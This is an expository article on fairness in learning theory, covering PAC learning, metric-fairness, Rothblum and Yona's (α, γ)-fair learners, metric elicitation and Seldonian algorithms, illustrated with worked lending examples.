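# Fair learning in the probably-approximately-correct framework: what an (α, γ)-fair algorithm is and why fairness needs an accuracy goal

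## Learning from samples and treating similar people alike

Fair machine learning studies how computer programs can learn from past cases to make fair and accurate decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a medical treatment. Much of the field's theory concerns the finished decision rule. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, instead defined fairness for the procedure that produces the rule from data. Their definition combines two older ideas. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave a mathematical standard for learning from random examples, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a fair rule treats similar people similarly, and defined this principle mathematically.

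### Probably approximately correct learning

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It describes each applicant by a few facts x, such as income and existing debt, and the outcome by a label y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Its records form a sample of m labelled examples (x, y). The theory assumes that these examples are independent draws from a probability distribution D, and that future applicants will come from D too. The bank does not know D, which can be any distribution. Valiant describes it as "determined arbitrarily by nature".

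A learning algorithm, or learner, is a procedure that takes the sample and outputs a predictor. A predictor is a function h that gives each person x a number between 0 and 1, the probability that this person receives label 1. If h(x) = 0.8, the chance of a wrong label is 0.2 if the applicant would repay and 0.8 if the applicant would default. In both cases this chance is |h(x) − y|, and its average over D is the error of h. Since D is unknown, a learner cannot compute the error, only the training error, which is the same average over the sample.

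The gap between training error and true error can be large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. Half of the papayas are tasty. A predictor that memorises the papayas already tasted and labels every other papaya "not tasty" has a training error of zero and a true error of one half. The usual remedy is to fix a hypothesis class H before looking at the data. H is a set of predictors, such as all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, and the learner is judged against the best predictor in H.

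Learning theory needs some restriction of this kind. The "no free lunch" theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* applies to any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels from a sample smaller than half the number of possible cases. For each such learner and sample size, there is a distribution that some labelling rule predicts perfectly, but on which the learner's output has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This happens because the labels of cases outside the sample could be anything, so the sample gives no information about them.

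A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) such that the learner, given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from a distribution D, outputs a predictor with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same learner and function must work for every error tolerance ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, and for every D whose labels some member of H predicts perfectly. Because m does not depend on D, the bank can work out how many records it needs without knowing anything about its applicants.

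Valiant's original version used one parameter for both tolerances, though he remarked that two would be more precise. It also required the learner to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Later writers often ask first how many examples learning needs, and only then how much computation.

The guarantee needs a "probably" because a random sample could consist of the same applicant over and over. No sample size makes that impossible, so the guarantee allows a probability δ of failure. It needs an "approximately" because even a typical sample is finite and misses rare cases, so it also allows an error ε. Valiant illustrates both allowances with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S types in unknown proportions. The aim is to find out which types it contains. He proved that after 2h(S + ln h)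 draws, the types still unseen make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn, except with probability below 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. This is enough because there are only ten types to find, and as long as the unseen types make up at least one percent of the urn, each draw has at least a one percent chance of turning up a new one. A type that accounts for one marble in a million will very probably not turn up in these draws, and the guarantee permits this.

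The function m(ε, δ) is a sample-complexity function, which gives a sufficient number of examples for each choice of tolerances. Many functions qualify, because any larger number is also enough, and *Understanding Machine Learning* reserves "sample complexity" for the smallest. For a finite class of |H| predictors, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples, rounded up, are enough. With a thousand predictors, an error tolerance of 5 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent, this comes to 231 examples.

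### Competing with the best predictor in a class

The definition so far assumes that some member of H predicts every label perfectly. Loan applicants will rarely oblige. Two people with the same recorded income and debt can differ in whether they repay, and then no predictor based on those facts gets both right. Agnostic PAC learning, which *Understanding Machine Learning* credits to work by Haussler in 1992, drops the assumption and changes the target. For every distribution D whatsoever, the learner's output h must satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

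error of h ≤ (lowest error of any predictor in H) + ε.

This guarantee is relative to the best predictor in H. If that predictor errs on 30 percent of applicants, a successful agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 may return one that errs on up to 35 percent. Someone who picks a poor class therefore gets a poor predictor, even though the learner meets the guarantee.

For a finite class H, an agnostic learner can output the predictor with the lowest training error. For any one predictor chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value) implies that training error and true error differ by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²), where m is the number of examples. Adding this up over all members of H bounds the probability that any of them is off by more than t. If every training error is within t = ε/2 of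 the true error, the predictor with the lowest training error has true error within ε of the lowest in H. Requiring the summed bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples.

In the example above, with a thousand predictors, the number of examples needed rises from 231 to 9,765. Most of the increase comes from squaring ε, so halving the error tolerance now quadruples the sample. Reducing the failure probability has a smaller effect, since cutting it from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises the number to 13,449, just under 40 percent more.

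A learner that needs few examples may still need a long time to run. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of |H|, while trying every member of H takes time proportional to |H|. If H contains all programs up to some length, the sample can be manageable even when trying every program would take too long to be practical.

A proper learner must output a member of H. An improper learner uses H only as a benchmark and may output any predictor whose error meets the same standard. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that improper learning is legitimate despite its name. It can be useful because a good predictor is sometimes easier to find in a larger set.

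### Similar people, similar treatment

PAC learning doesn't constrain how errors are distributed among people. A predictor with an error of 5 percent may make all its mistakes on one small group. Dwork and colleagues came to this problem through online advertising. A newspaper had reported that a credit-card company used tracking data on visitors to its website to choose which cards to show them, raising the concern that minorities would see worse offers. Deleting race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because months of browsing history can encode it.

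Their remedy starts with a similarity metric, a function d that gives any two people x and x' a distance d(x, x') between 0 and 1. A distance of 0 means that the task at hand gives no reason to treat the two people differently. The distance is the same in both directions, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. The metric is specific to a task, so two people may be close together as borrowers and far apart as patients. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They conceded that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the hardest parts of their framework. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the same difficulty as a reason to use a different approach. Everything that follows takes the metric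 as given, so any flaws in the metric carry over.

Given d, a predictor h is fair if, for every pair of people x and x',

|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d(x, x').

Rothblum and Yona call this condition perfect metric-fairness. If two applicants are at distance 0.1, the predictor may give them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.55, but not 0.62 and 0.48. (The original condition allows any number of outcomes and compares the two people's probability distributions over them by statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability. With two outcomes this is just |h(x) − h(x')|.)

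Because h outputs probabilities, treatment can change gradually from one person to the next. If h could output only yes or no, the left-hand side would always be 0 or 1, and any two people at a distance below 1 would have to receive the same decision. A lender with a cut-off would then violate the fairness condition wherever two applicants on either side of it were even slightly alike.

The condition only limits differences in treatment. It does not require treating dissimilar people differently, and it does not determine who should be treated better. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two advertisers subject to the same metric of creditworthiness can both comply, even though one wants customers with good credit and the other wants customers with poor credit. Even a predictor that treats everybody identically complies, so choosing among fair predictors requires another criterion, which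 in their framework is the interests of the firm that makes the decisions.

They express those interests as a loss for each person and each outcome, and look for the fair predictor with the lowest average loss. For a known, finite set of people this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the numbers h(x), one per person. Person x's expected loss is h(x) times the loss from label 1 plus (1 − h(x)) times the loss from label 0, which is linear in h(x). Each fairness condition is a pair of linear inequalities. A thousand people give a thousand unknowns and 999,000 fairness inequalities.

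An example with two people shows how the fairness constraint can increase error. Suppose Ann would repay and Bob would default, each wrong label counts as an error of 1, and the distance between them under the metric is 0.2. The best predictor without the constraint gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, with no error. The constraint allows Ann's number to exceed Bob's by at most 0.2, which raises the lowest possible average error to 0.4. Giving Ann 0.6 and Bob 0.4 achieves this minimum, as does giving Ann 1 and Bob 0.8.

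### Fairness between groups

Other definitions of fairness compare groups, such as two ethnic groups, and need no metric. In the form that Hardt and colleagues give them, for two groups and labels 0 and 1, the main ones are:

- Statistical parity (also called demographic parity): the probability of receiving label 1 is the same in both groups.
- Equal opportunity: among people whose true label is 1, the probability of receiving label 1 is the same in both groups.
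- Equalised odds: the equality in equal opportunity holds, and it also holds among people whose true label is 0.

Dwork and colleagues thought statistical parity was too weak by itself. A firm could satisfy it by deliberately picking unqualified members of a minority and then cite their poor results as grounds for discrimination.

### From a list of people to a sample

The linear program needs a complete list of the people concerned, but a bank that learns from past applicants has no list of future ones. Dwork and colleagues mention this difficulty in a remark, where they call extending a predictor from a subsample to everyone an "additional challenge". Elsewhere in the paper they describe one method, which treats each new person like the nearest person on the list. If the nearest person is always within distance r, the triangle inequality ensures that this method violates the fairness condition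 by at most 2r. But a random sample isn't guaranteed to include someone that close to each new person, just as Valiant's draws aren't guaranteed to include the one marble in a million.

The difficulty is milder for the group definitions. Hardt and colleagues observe that with two groups and two labels, everything depends on eight numbers, which can be estimated very accurately from a sample if the groups are reasonably balanced. They then assume that the distribution is known. Perfect metric-fairness covers every pair of people, including people outside the sample, so it cannot be reduced to a few averages. Rothblum and Yona point out that a predictor can satisfy it on the whole training sample while discriminating against a small group that is absent from the sample. They therefore relaxed the condition to tolerate a small share of unfairly treated pairs. This condition applies to the predictor,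 and we still need to define fairness for the procedure that learns the predictor from a sample.

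## When a predictor counts as approximately fair

The relaxed condition of Rothblum and Yona concerns a random pair of people. Draw x and x' independently from the population, and fix a slack γ of at least 0. The predictor h treats the pair unfairly if h(x) and h(x') differ by more than d(x, x') + γ. The metric-fairness loss of h is the probability of drawing such a pair:

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x')| > d(x, x') + γ ].

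A predictor is (α, γ)-fair if its metric-fairness loss is at most α. When α and γ are both 0, the predictor is perfectly metric-fair, except possibly on a set of pairs with probability 0.

The slack γ loosens the limit a little for every pair. With γ = 0.1, two applicants at distance 0 may receive 0.60 and 0.70, but not 0.60 and 0.75. The tolerance α lets a small share of pairs exceed even this looser limit by any amount. With α = 0.01, two applicants at distance 0 may receive 0 and 1 in one pair out of a hundred.

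### A worked example

Suppose each applicant has a score s, scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the distance between applicants with scores s and s' is |s − s'|. An applicant repays if and only if s is at least 1/2. Let γ be 0.1.

The predictor h(s) = s has a loss of 0, because the difference in treatment always equals the distance.

A hard cut-off gives 1 to everyone with a score of at least 1/2 and 0 to everyone else. It treats a pair unfairly when the two scores lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and are less than 0.9 apart. Two random scores lie on opposite sides with probability 1/2. We subtract the probability that they are at least 0.9 apart, since all such pairs lie on opposite sides. In the unit square of pairs (s, s'), these pairs fill two corner triangles with legs of length 0.1 and a total area of 0.1² = 0.01. The loss is therefore 1/2 − γ² = 0.49.

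A ramp looks like a compromise between the two. It gives 0 to low scores (below 0.25) and 1 to high scores (above 0.75), and rises with slope 2 across the middle range. Let s be the smaller score of a pair.

- Two low scores, or two high ones, receive the same number, so these pairs are never unfair.
- Two middle scores receive numbers that differ by twice their distance. The pair is unfair if the scores are more than 0.1 apart, which contributes 0.16 to the loss.
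- For a low score s and a middle score s', the difference in treatment is 2s' − 0.5. This exceeds the distance by more than 0.1 if s + s' is above 0.6, which contributes 0.1375. Pairs of a middle and a high score are the mirror image and contribute another 0.1375.
- A low and a high score receive 0 and 1. The pair is unfair unless the scores are at least 0.9 apart, which contributes 0.125 − 0.01 = 0.115.

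The total is 0.55, so the ramp has a higher loss than the cut-off. It breaks the limit for more pairs, but by smaller amounts. Under the cut-off, two applicants with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 receive 0 and 1, so the difference in treatment exceeds their distance by almost 1. Under the ramp this excess is never more than 0.5. The metric-fairness loss counts violations and ignores their size. (Rothblum and Yona also define a loss that adds up the sizes, which is easier to optimise.)

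As a result, the choice of γ can change which predictor looks fairer:

| Predictor | Loss at γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(s) = s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Cut-off | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The ramp overtakes the cut-off at a slack of about 0.134. Someone who compares predictors by their loss at a single γ could miss this.

### What a sample can show

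Like the error, the metric-fairness loss depends on the unknown distribution D, so a bank can only estimate it. Rothblum and Yona split the sample into pairs, with each person in only one pair, and use the share of unfair pairs as the estimate. Pairs that shared a person would not be independent.

A sample of 1,000 people gives 500 such pairs. Suppose the bank chose its predictor before drawing the sample, and none of the 500 pairs is unfair. A predictor with a loss of 0.6 percent or more would produce no unfair pairs less than 5 percent of the time, so the bank can be reasonably confident that the loss is below 0.6 percent. But however large the sample, finding no unfair pairs would not prove that the loss is exactly 0.

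Checking all 499,500 possible pairs would still not protect a group that is absent from the sample, and small groups often are. A sample of 1,000 has a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of missing a minority that makes up 0.1 percent of applicants. The relaxed condition makes it possible to test fairness on a sample, but it does not protect such a minority either. With α = 0.01, a predictor that is otherwise fair may give every member of the minority 0, because a random pair includes a member with probability just under 0.2 percent, and the loss cannot rise by more than that.

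Approximate fairness also changes what an individual can prove. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of unfairness. Perfect metric-fairness meets this standard because an applicant can refute it by finding one similar person who received a very different prediction. The same pair does not refute (0.01, 0.1)-fairness, because it may belong to the one percent of pairs that the definition allows as exceptions.

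### From pairs to people

The loss is defined over pairs of people, but a regulator may want to know how many individuals a predictor treats badly. A predictor h wrongs x relative to x' if it treats the pair unfairly. Rothblum and Yona proved that if h is (α, γ)-fair and α₁·α₂ ≥ α, then h wrongs at most a fraction α₁ of people relative to more than a fraction α₂ of the population.

To prove this, let v(x) be the fraction of the population relative to whom h wrongs person x. Drawing a random pair amounts to drawing x and then x', so the average of v(x) over the population is the metric-fairness loss, which is at most α. If v(x) were above α₂ for more than a fraction α₁ of people, those people alone would bring the average above α₁·α₂, and therefore above α, which is a contradiction.

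If α = 0.01 and α₁ = α₂ = 0.1, the predictor wrongs at most a tenth of people relative to more than a tenth of the population. The corresponding bound also holds for every other split of α into α₁ and α₂. For example, the same predictor wrongs at most 2 percent of people relative to more than half of the population.

The argument also shows that if a group makes up a fraction p of the population, the average of v(x) among its members is at most α/p. With α = 0.01, the bound is 10 percent for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 50 percent for one that makes up 2 percent. For a group of 1 percent or less, the bound is 100 percent or more, so it provides no guarantee. The groups don't have to be named in advance, which Rothblum and Yona see as an advantage over definitions that protect a fixed list of groups. They place their definition between individual and group fairness.

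The definition of "wronged" is symmetric, so a person whom the predictor favours over similar people also counts as wronged. The hard cut-off in the worked example wrongs every applicant, including those with the highest scores, relative to at least 40 percent of the population.

### Who goes unprotected

The worked example shows how badly an approximately fair predictor can treat a small group. Consider a predictor that gives 0 to applicants with scores between 0.800 and 0.809 and uses h(s) = s for everyone else. The applicants who receive 0 make up 0.9 percent of the population, and all of them would repay. The predictor treats each of them unfairly relative to about 54 percent of the population, which is almost everyone with a score above 0.45. The probability that a random pair includes one of them and someone with a score above 0.45 is less than 2 × 0.009 × 0.55 = 0.0099, so the predictor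 is (0.01, 0.1)-fair.

A predictor can treat a group of up to α/2 of the population arbitrarily and still count as approximately fair, as long as it is fair to everyone else, because a random pair includes a member of the group with probability at most α. With α = 0.01, a lender with a million applicants could treat 5,000 of them this way. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their definition guarantees nothing to a single individual or a small group, and that this is a problem in some settings.

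A less obvious weakness is that α is a share of all pairs, including the many pairs of people who have little in common. Suppose a population has 1,000 equally large types, with distance 0 within a type and distance 1 between types. Only 0.1 percent of random pairs fall within a type, and a predictor may treat the other pairs in any way. With α = 0.01, every predictor is then approximately fair, even one that decides by race within each type. So α has to be small compared with the share of pairs that are similar. Alternatively, one can count violations only among similar pairs, as *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) does when evaluating risk scores for criminal defendants.

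### Where the metric comes from

Dwork and colleagues pointed out that institutions already use metrics, openly or not. For example, lenders compare credit scores, and a cardiology project was building software to find patients similar to the one a doctor is treating. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, replied that credit scores may encode past discrimination, and that for a large population it may be impossible even to write down all the distances.

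They proposed asking a panel of experts for the distances in a small random sample of pairs. For an unrestricted metric, such a sample cannot guarantee perfect metric-fairness, so they used a weaker condition. It applies to a chosen collection of sets of pairs, where one set might contain all pairs of one person from group A and one from group B. In each set, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most a small constant. Because the condition compares averages, a predictor can treat one pair too differently if it treats another more alike than necessary. The condition also protects only the groups that the chosen sets can pick out. An (α, γ)-fair predictor protects every group that is large enough, but Rothblum and Yona's learner needs to know the whole metric.

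Other researchers try to learn the whole metric from simpler judgments. Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020), in *Abstracting Fairness*, consider a judge who can only accept or reject a complete decision rule as fair. Each accepted rule yields a coarse metric, in which the distance between two people is 0 if they receive the same decision and 1 otherwise. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies mainly on questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", plus a few requests for numerical distances. People find comparing easier than giving distances, but the method needs every comparison to be correct.

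Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only the comparisons and allow for mistakes. They assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, x') = √( (x − x')ᵀ K (x − x') ),

where x and x' are lists of features and the matrix K determines how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. They also assume that the odds of the answer "j" are exp(d(i, k)² − d(i, j)²). If j and k are equally far from i, the answer is a coin toss. If the squared distance to k is larger by 2, the expert answers "j" 88 percent of the time.

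Their algorithm computes a rough first estimate of K and then improves it step by step, making the observed answers more probable. They proved that with n people and T steps, the error in K is at most a constant times e⁻ᵀ + 1/n. They then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric, on two synthetic datasets and three real ones about employment, credit-card default and diabetes. A measure of the networks' fairness differed by at most 0.6 percent between the estimated and true metrics.

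The researchers generated both the true metric and the answers by computer, so these experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form, but not that human judgments have that form. The method also needs a great many answers. The synthetic experiments used half of all possible questions about 120 people, or roughly 840,000 answers. The comparisons alone also cannot determine how differently a predictor may treat two people. In this model, the scale of the distances reflects how consistently experts answer, so the fairness condition needs an extra factor to convert distance into an allowed difference in treatment.

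Shah asked people which defendants are similar and how much their risk scores may differ, using records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Ten annotators judged whether a risk tool should treat two defendants similarly, for 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian ones. They agreed moderately, scoring 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Sixty other respondents then saw pairs of similar defendants with their risk scores and judged whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. In the panel of Black respondents, the median respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of 0.039. In the panel of white respondents, that gap was 0.063, though the data do not establish that the two populations differ. These gaps are the closest thing to an empirical value for γ, and both are well below the 0.1 used in the worked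 example.

Before anyone can estimate a metric, someone has to decide which features it may use. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records but opposite risk predictions. Participants who saw only the records rated the opposite predictions as fair 54 percent of the time. The rate was 56 percent when race was added, 54 percent when sex was added and 58 percent when age was added, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers considered the paired defendants highly similar, so these ratings suggest that participants had a different idea of similarity or did not think that it requires equal treatment.

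Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a metric for such tools should include age and sex but ignore race. Since the ratings did not separate the three features, this conclusion rests mainly on legal and policy arguments. If the metric used race, a Black and a white defendant with identical records would be some distance apart, so opposite predictions for them could count as fair.

An (α, γ)-fair predictor can remain approximately fair when the metric has some error. Suppose the estimated distance exceeds the true one by at most η, except for a fraction β of pairs. For the other pairs, if the difference in treatment is at most the estimated distance plus γ, it is also at most the true distance plus γ + η. A predictor that is (α, γ)-fair under the estimate is therefore (α + β, γ + η)-fair under the true metric. If β = 0.02 and η = 0.05, for example, (0.01, 0.1)-fairness becomes (0.03, 0.15)-fairness.

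This calculation assumes that a true metric exists. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that many tasks have no such metric because the moral values involved have no common scale. Fleisher also warns that a learned metric can encode the implicit bias of the people who supplied the judgments, and that choosing a metric requires prior moral judgments, so similar treatment cannot define fairness. Leaving race out of a metric is one such judgment, and comparing more defendants would not settle it.

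## When a learning algorithm counts as fair

A bank that retrains its predictor every year can check each new predictor after training. It may also want to know beforehand whether its training procedure reliably produces fair ones. Rothblum and Yona define this property as follows. A learning algorithm A is (α, γ)-fair for a metric d if there is a function m_A(α, γ, δ) such that, for every distribution D, every δ between 0 and 1 and every sample size m ≥ m_A(α, γ, δ),

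Pr[ A(S) is (α, γ)-fair ] > 1 − δ.

Here S is a sample of m independent examples from D, and A(S) is the predictor the learner outputs for S. Whether A(S) is (α, γ)-fair depends on random pairs from the whole population D, and the learner has never seen most of that population.

### The order of the conditions

Fairness is judged against a metric chosen beforehand, so a learner can be fair for one metric and unfair for another. In the worked example with scores between 0 and 1, a learner that always outputs h(s) = s is fair for the metric |s − s'|. Under a stricter metric that halves every distance, the same learner treats 64 percent of pairs unfairly at γ = 0.1.

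The function m_A comes next, before the distribution, because one function has to work for every population, as in PAC learning. If the distribution came first, each population could have its own sufficient number of examples, and the bank could not find out which number applied to its population.

The guarantee must also hold for every δ, however small, so the chance of failure has to approach zero as the sample grows. A learner that outputs an unfair predictor one time in a thousand, whatever the sample size, does not qualify, because no number of examples reduces its failure rate to δ = 0.0005.

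The definition does not make clear whether α and γ are fixed. The name "(α, γ)-fair" suggests that they are, but m_A takes them as arguments, as if they could vary. Suppose a learner always outputs the ramp from the worked example. If α and γ are fixed, this learner is (0.01, 0.5)-fair, because the ramp's differences in treatment never exceed the distance by more than 0.5. If they can vary, m_A must also give a sufficient number of examples for γ = 0.1. No such number exists, because the ramp's loss on uniformly distributed scores is 0.55 for any sample size. Rothblum and Yona's later definition of PACF learning, which adds an accuracy goal, avoids the ambiguity by requiring the guarantee for every α and γ.

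There are also two smaller gaps, neither of which affects the results. Rothblum and Yona require the arguments of m_A to lie strictly between 0 and 1, but later call a learner that ignores its data (0, 0)-fair. The notation A(S) also omits the metric, which their learner receives as an input.

### Three kinds of chance

Chance enters three times between the bank's records and a decision about an applicant.

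Chance first enters when the bank draws its sample and the learner makes any random choices of its own. δ limits how often this procedure produces a predictor that is not (α, γ)-fair. Once training is over, the predictor either is (α, γ)-fair or is not, and δ no longer applies to it. If a thousand banks draw separate, sufficiently large samples from the same population with δ = 0.01, fewer than ten of them on average will end up with a predictor that is not (α, γ)-fair.

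The parameter α concerns the second, which is the draw of a random pair of people. With α = 0.01, each of the other banks may still treat one percent of pairs unfairly.

The third is the decision itself. If two identical applicants both have h(x) = 0.5, the predictor grants a loan to exactly one of them half the time. This isn't unfair under the definition, which compares their probabilities of getting a loan, not the outcomes.

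Keeping α and δ separate matters because learners with the same average loss can differ in how often they produce a predictor with high loss. For example, two learners' predictors might both have an average loss of 1 percent over all samples. The first learner's predictor has a loss of 1 percent every time. The second learner's predictor usually has zero loss, but one time in fifty it has a loss of 50 percent. With α = 0.01, the first learner meets the condition for every δ, and the second fails it for any δ of 0.02 or less.

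On an unlucky sample, the definition sets no limit on how unfair the output may be. Rothblum and Yona call this a "complete fairness failure". The failure can also be built into the learner. Suppose a learner outputs the hard cut-off with probability 1/m and h(s) = s otherwise. This learner is fair for the metric |s − s'|, and for δ = 0.01 a sample of 101 is enough. The definition doesn't require any warning to the bank when the learner outputs the cut-off.

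### What the definition leaves out

The metric-fairness loss depends only on who is in the population and what numbers they receive, so reversing every label would not change which predictors are fair. A bank can therefore include rejected applicants in a test of metric-fairness, even though it never finds out whether they would have repaid. It could not include them in a test of equal opportunity or equalised odds, because those depend on true labels.

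The definition doesn't limit error either, so a fair learner may be wrong about almost everybody. PAC learnability is a property of a hypothesis class, whereas fairness in Rothblum and Yona's sense is a property of a single learner, whose error isn't compared with that of the hypotheses in any class. Even a learner that ignores its data can therefore be fair.

### Fair on the sample, unfair on the population

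A learner can have zero fairness loss on its sample and still fail the definition. Suppose a learner gives 0.5 to every score in its sample and applies the hard cut-off to all other scores. Everyone in the sample receives the same number, so the loss on the sample is 0 even without slack. But if scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a new applicant's score is almost certainly not in the sample. The loss on the population is therefore that of the cut-off, 0.49 at γ = 0.1. Adding more records would not change this, so no function m_A exists.

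Rothblum and Yona call this kind of result a "false facade" of fairness. It corresponds to the papaya taster's zero training error.

The memorising learner does better when there are few possible scores. Suppose the bank rounds scores to 1,000 values. Valiant's urn result then shows that after about 402,000 draws, there is a more than 99.5 percent chance that the unseen scores make up less than 0.5 percent of the population. When this happens, a random pair includes an unseen score less than 1 percent of the time, so the predictor is (0.01, 0)-fair. The learner meets the definition only because its sample includes the scores of almost everyone in the population. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe each applicant, there are about a million possible descriptions, and the same calculation gives 419 million draws.

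When there are infinitely many descriptions, the order of the conditions determines whether some learners count as fair. Suppose people are described by serial numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and the metric puts everyone at distance 0. The learner gives 0.5 to everyone in the sample. It gives everyone else 0 if their number is even and 1 if it is odd. For any one distribution, a large enough sample covers nearly everyone. But no sample size works for all distributions, because the population could be spread evenly over far more numbers than the sample contains. This learner is therefore unfair under the definition, but it would count as fair if m_A could depend on D.

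A bank can detect the memorising learner by testing its predictor on new people. If scores are uniformly distributed, the predictor would treat about 245 of 500 new pairs unfairly. Restricting the learner to a limited class of predictors also helps, because with enough examples every predictor in the class is nearly as fair on the population as on the sample.

### Algorithms that may decline to answer

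Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built the test on new people into the learner. Their user chooses a function g, which is positive for any predictor that behaves unacceptably, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr[ g(A(S)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. If g(h) is the metric-fairness loss of h minus α, the condition is almost the same as Rothblum and Yona's, except that it contains no m_A and applies at every sample size. An algorithm can meet this condition because it may return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable.

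Their basic algorithm uses 20 percent of the data to choose a candidate predictor and the other 80 percent for a safety test. It releases the candidate only if the test gives enough confidence that g is at most 0. The split is essential because a candidate chosen using the test data could pass in the same way as the memorising learner.

A safety test for metric-fairness could be as simple as the earlier check for unfair pairs. Suppose the bank sets aside 299 pairs and releases the candidate only if it treats none of them unfairly. The chance of releasing a candidate that isn't (0.01, γ)-fair is then below 5 percent, no matter how the bank found it. But the test also rejects many fair predictors. For example, one with a loss of 0.5 percent passes only 22 percent of the time.

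The 5 percent refers to all runs of the procedure, including those that end without a solution. Suppose every candidate has a loss of 1.1 percent. About 3.7 percent of them pass, so the guarantee holds, yet every predictor the bank receives exceeds its limit. A bank that has just received a predictor therefore can't conclude that the predictor is fair with 95 percent probability. The guarantee applies before the data come in, when someone is deciding whether to adopt the procedure.

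Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for their strictest algorithms. It holds for any distribution but is conservative. In the example above, it would require 14,979 pairs with none unfair, about fifty times as many as the simple test requires. They acknowledge that such algorithms can need impractical amounts of data. Their "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms instead use Student's t-test, which needs less data but relies on assumptions that are only approximately true.

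Three standard methods predicted the grade averages of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams, and their predictions were too high for men and too low for women. On the same records, two quasi-Seldonian methods kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 with a probability of about 95 percent.

The standard methods might have remained unfair even with more data. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), includes a simulation with two equally large groups of job applicants, whose average aptitudes are 1 and −1. An applicant's résumé quality, x, is their aptitude plus random noise, and the most accurate prediction of aptitude is 2x/3. On average, this prediction is too low by 1/3 for the first group and too high by 1/3 for the second. An ordinary learner approaches this formula as its sample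 grows, so by this measure it remains unfair however much data it has.

The answer "No Solution Found" is most useful when there is a fallback, such as the bank's current lending rule. But the guarantee doesn't cover the current rule, which may be unfair. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not suit applications that require an answer other than "No Solution Found". They also note that an algorithm that always gives this answer is trivially Seldonian, and they rely on the designer's measure of usefulness to rule it out.

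*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to a setting where one organisation converts personal data into a form that others use to train predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor trained on the converted data should satisfy statistical parity to within a chosen tolerance. The safety test needs the least fair predictor that anyone could build, which Luo and colleagues approximate with one they train themselves. If someone else can build a less fair predictor, the test may approve data that it should have rejected.

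### Fairness in the limit of large samples

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the predictor with the lowest training error. The fair version chooses only among predictors whose unfairness on the sample is below some limit. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a general version for group definitions of fairness. With two groups and two labels, this version compares how often the predictor is right about each group, separately for people with true label 0 and true label 1. The average difference should be at most ε, and ε = 0 gives equalised odds.

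The theorem bounds both the unfairness and the error of the algorithm's output. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output's unfairness on the population is at most ε plus a margin, and its error is at most that of the best fair predictor in the class plus another margin. Both margins shrink to zero as the sample grows. For common classes, the fairness margin depends on the number of examples for each combination of group and label, and it halves when that number quadruples.

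The output is guaranteed to respect ε itself only in the limit as the sample grows, because of how the method caps unfairness on the sample. Suppose a regulator allows an unfairness of 0.05, and every predictor's unfairness on the sample is within 0.02 of its true value.

- A learner that accepts values up to 0.07 on the sample never rejects a predictor that truly meets the regulator's limit. But it may output one with a true value of 0.09.
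- A learner that accepts values only up to 0.03 always meets the regulator's limit. But it may reject a predictor with a true value of 0.04, and it is certain to keep only those with true values of 0.01 or less.

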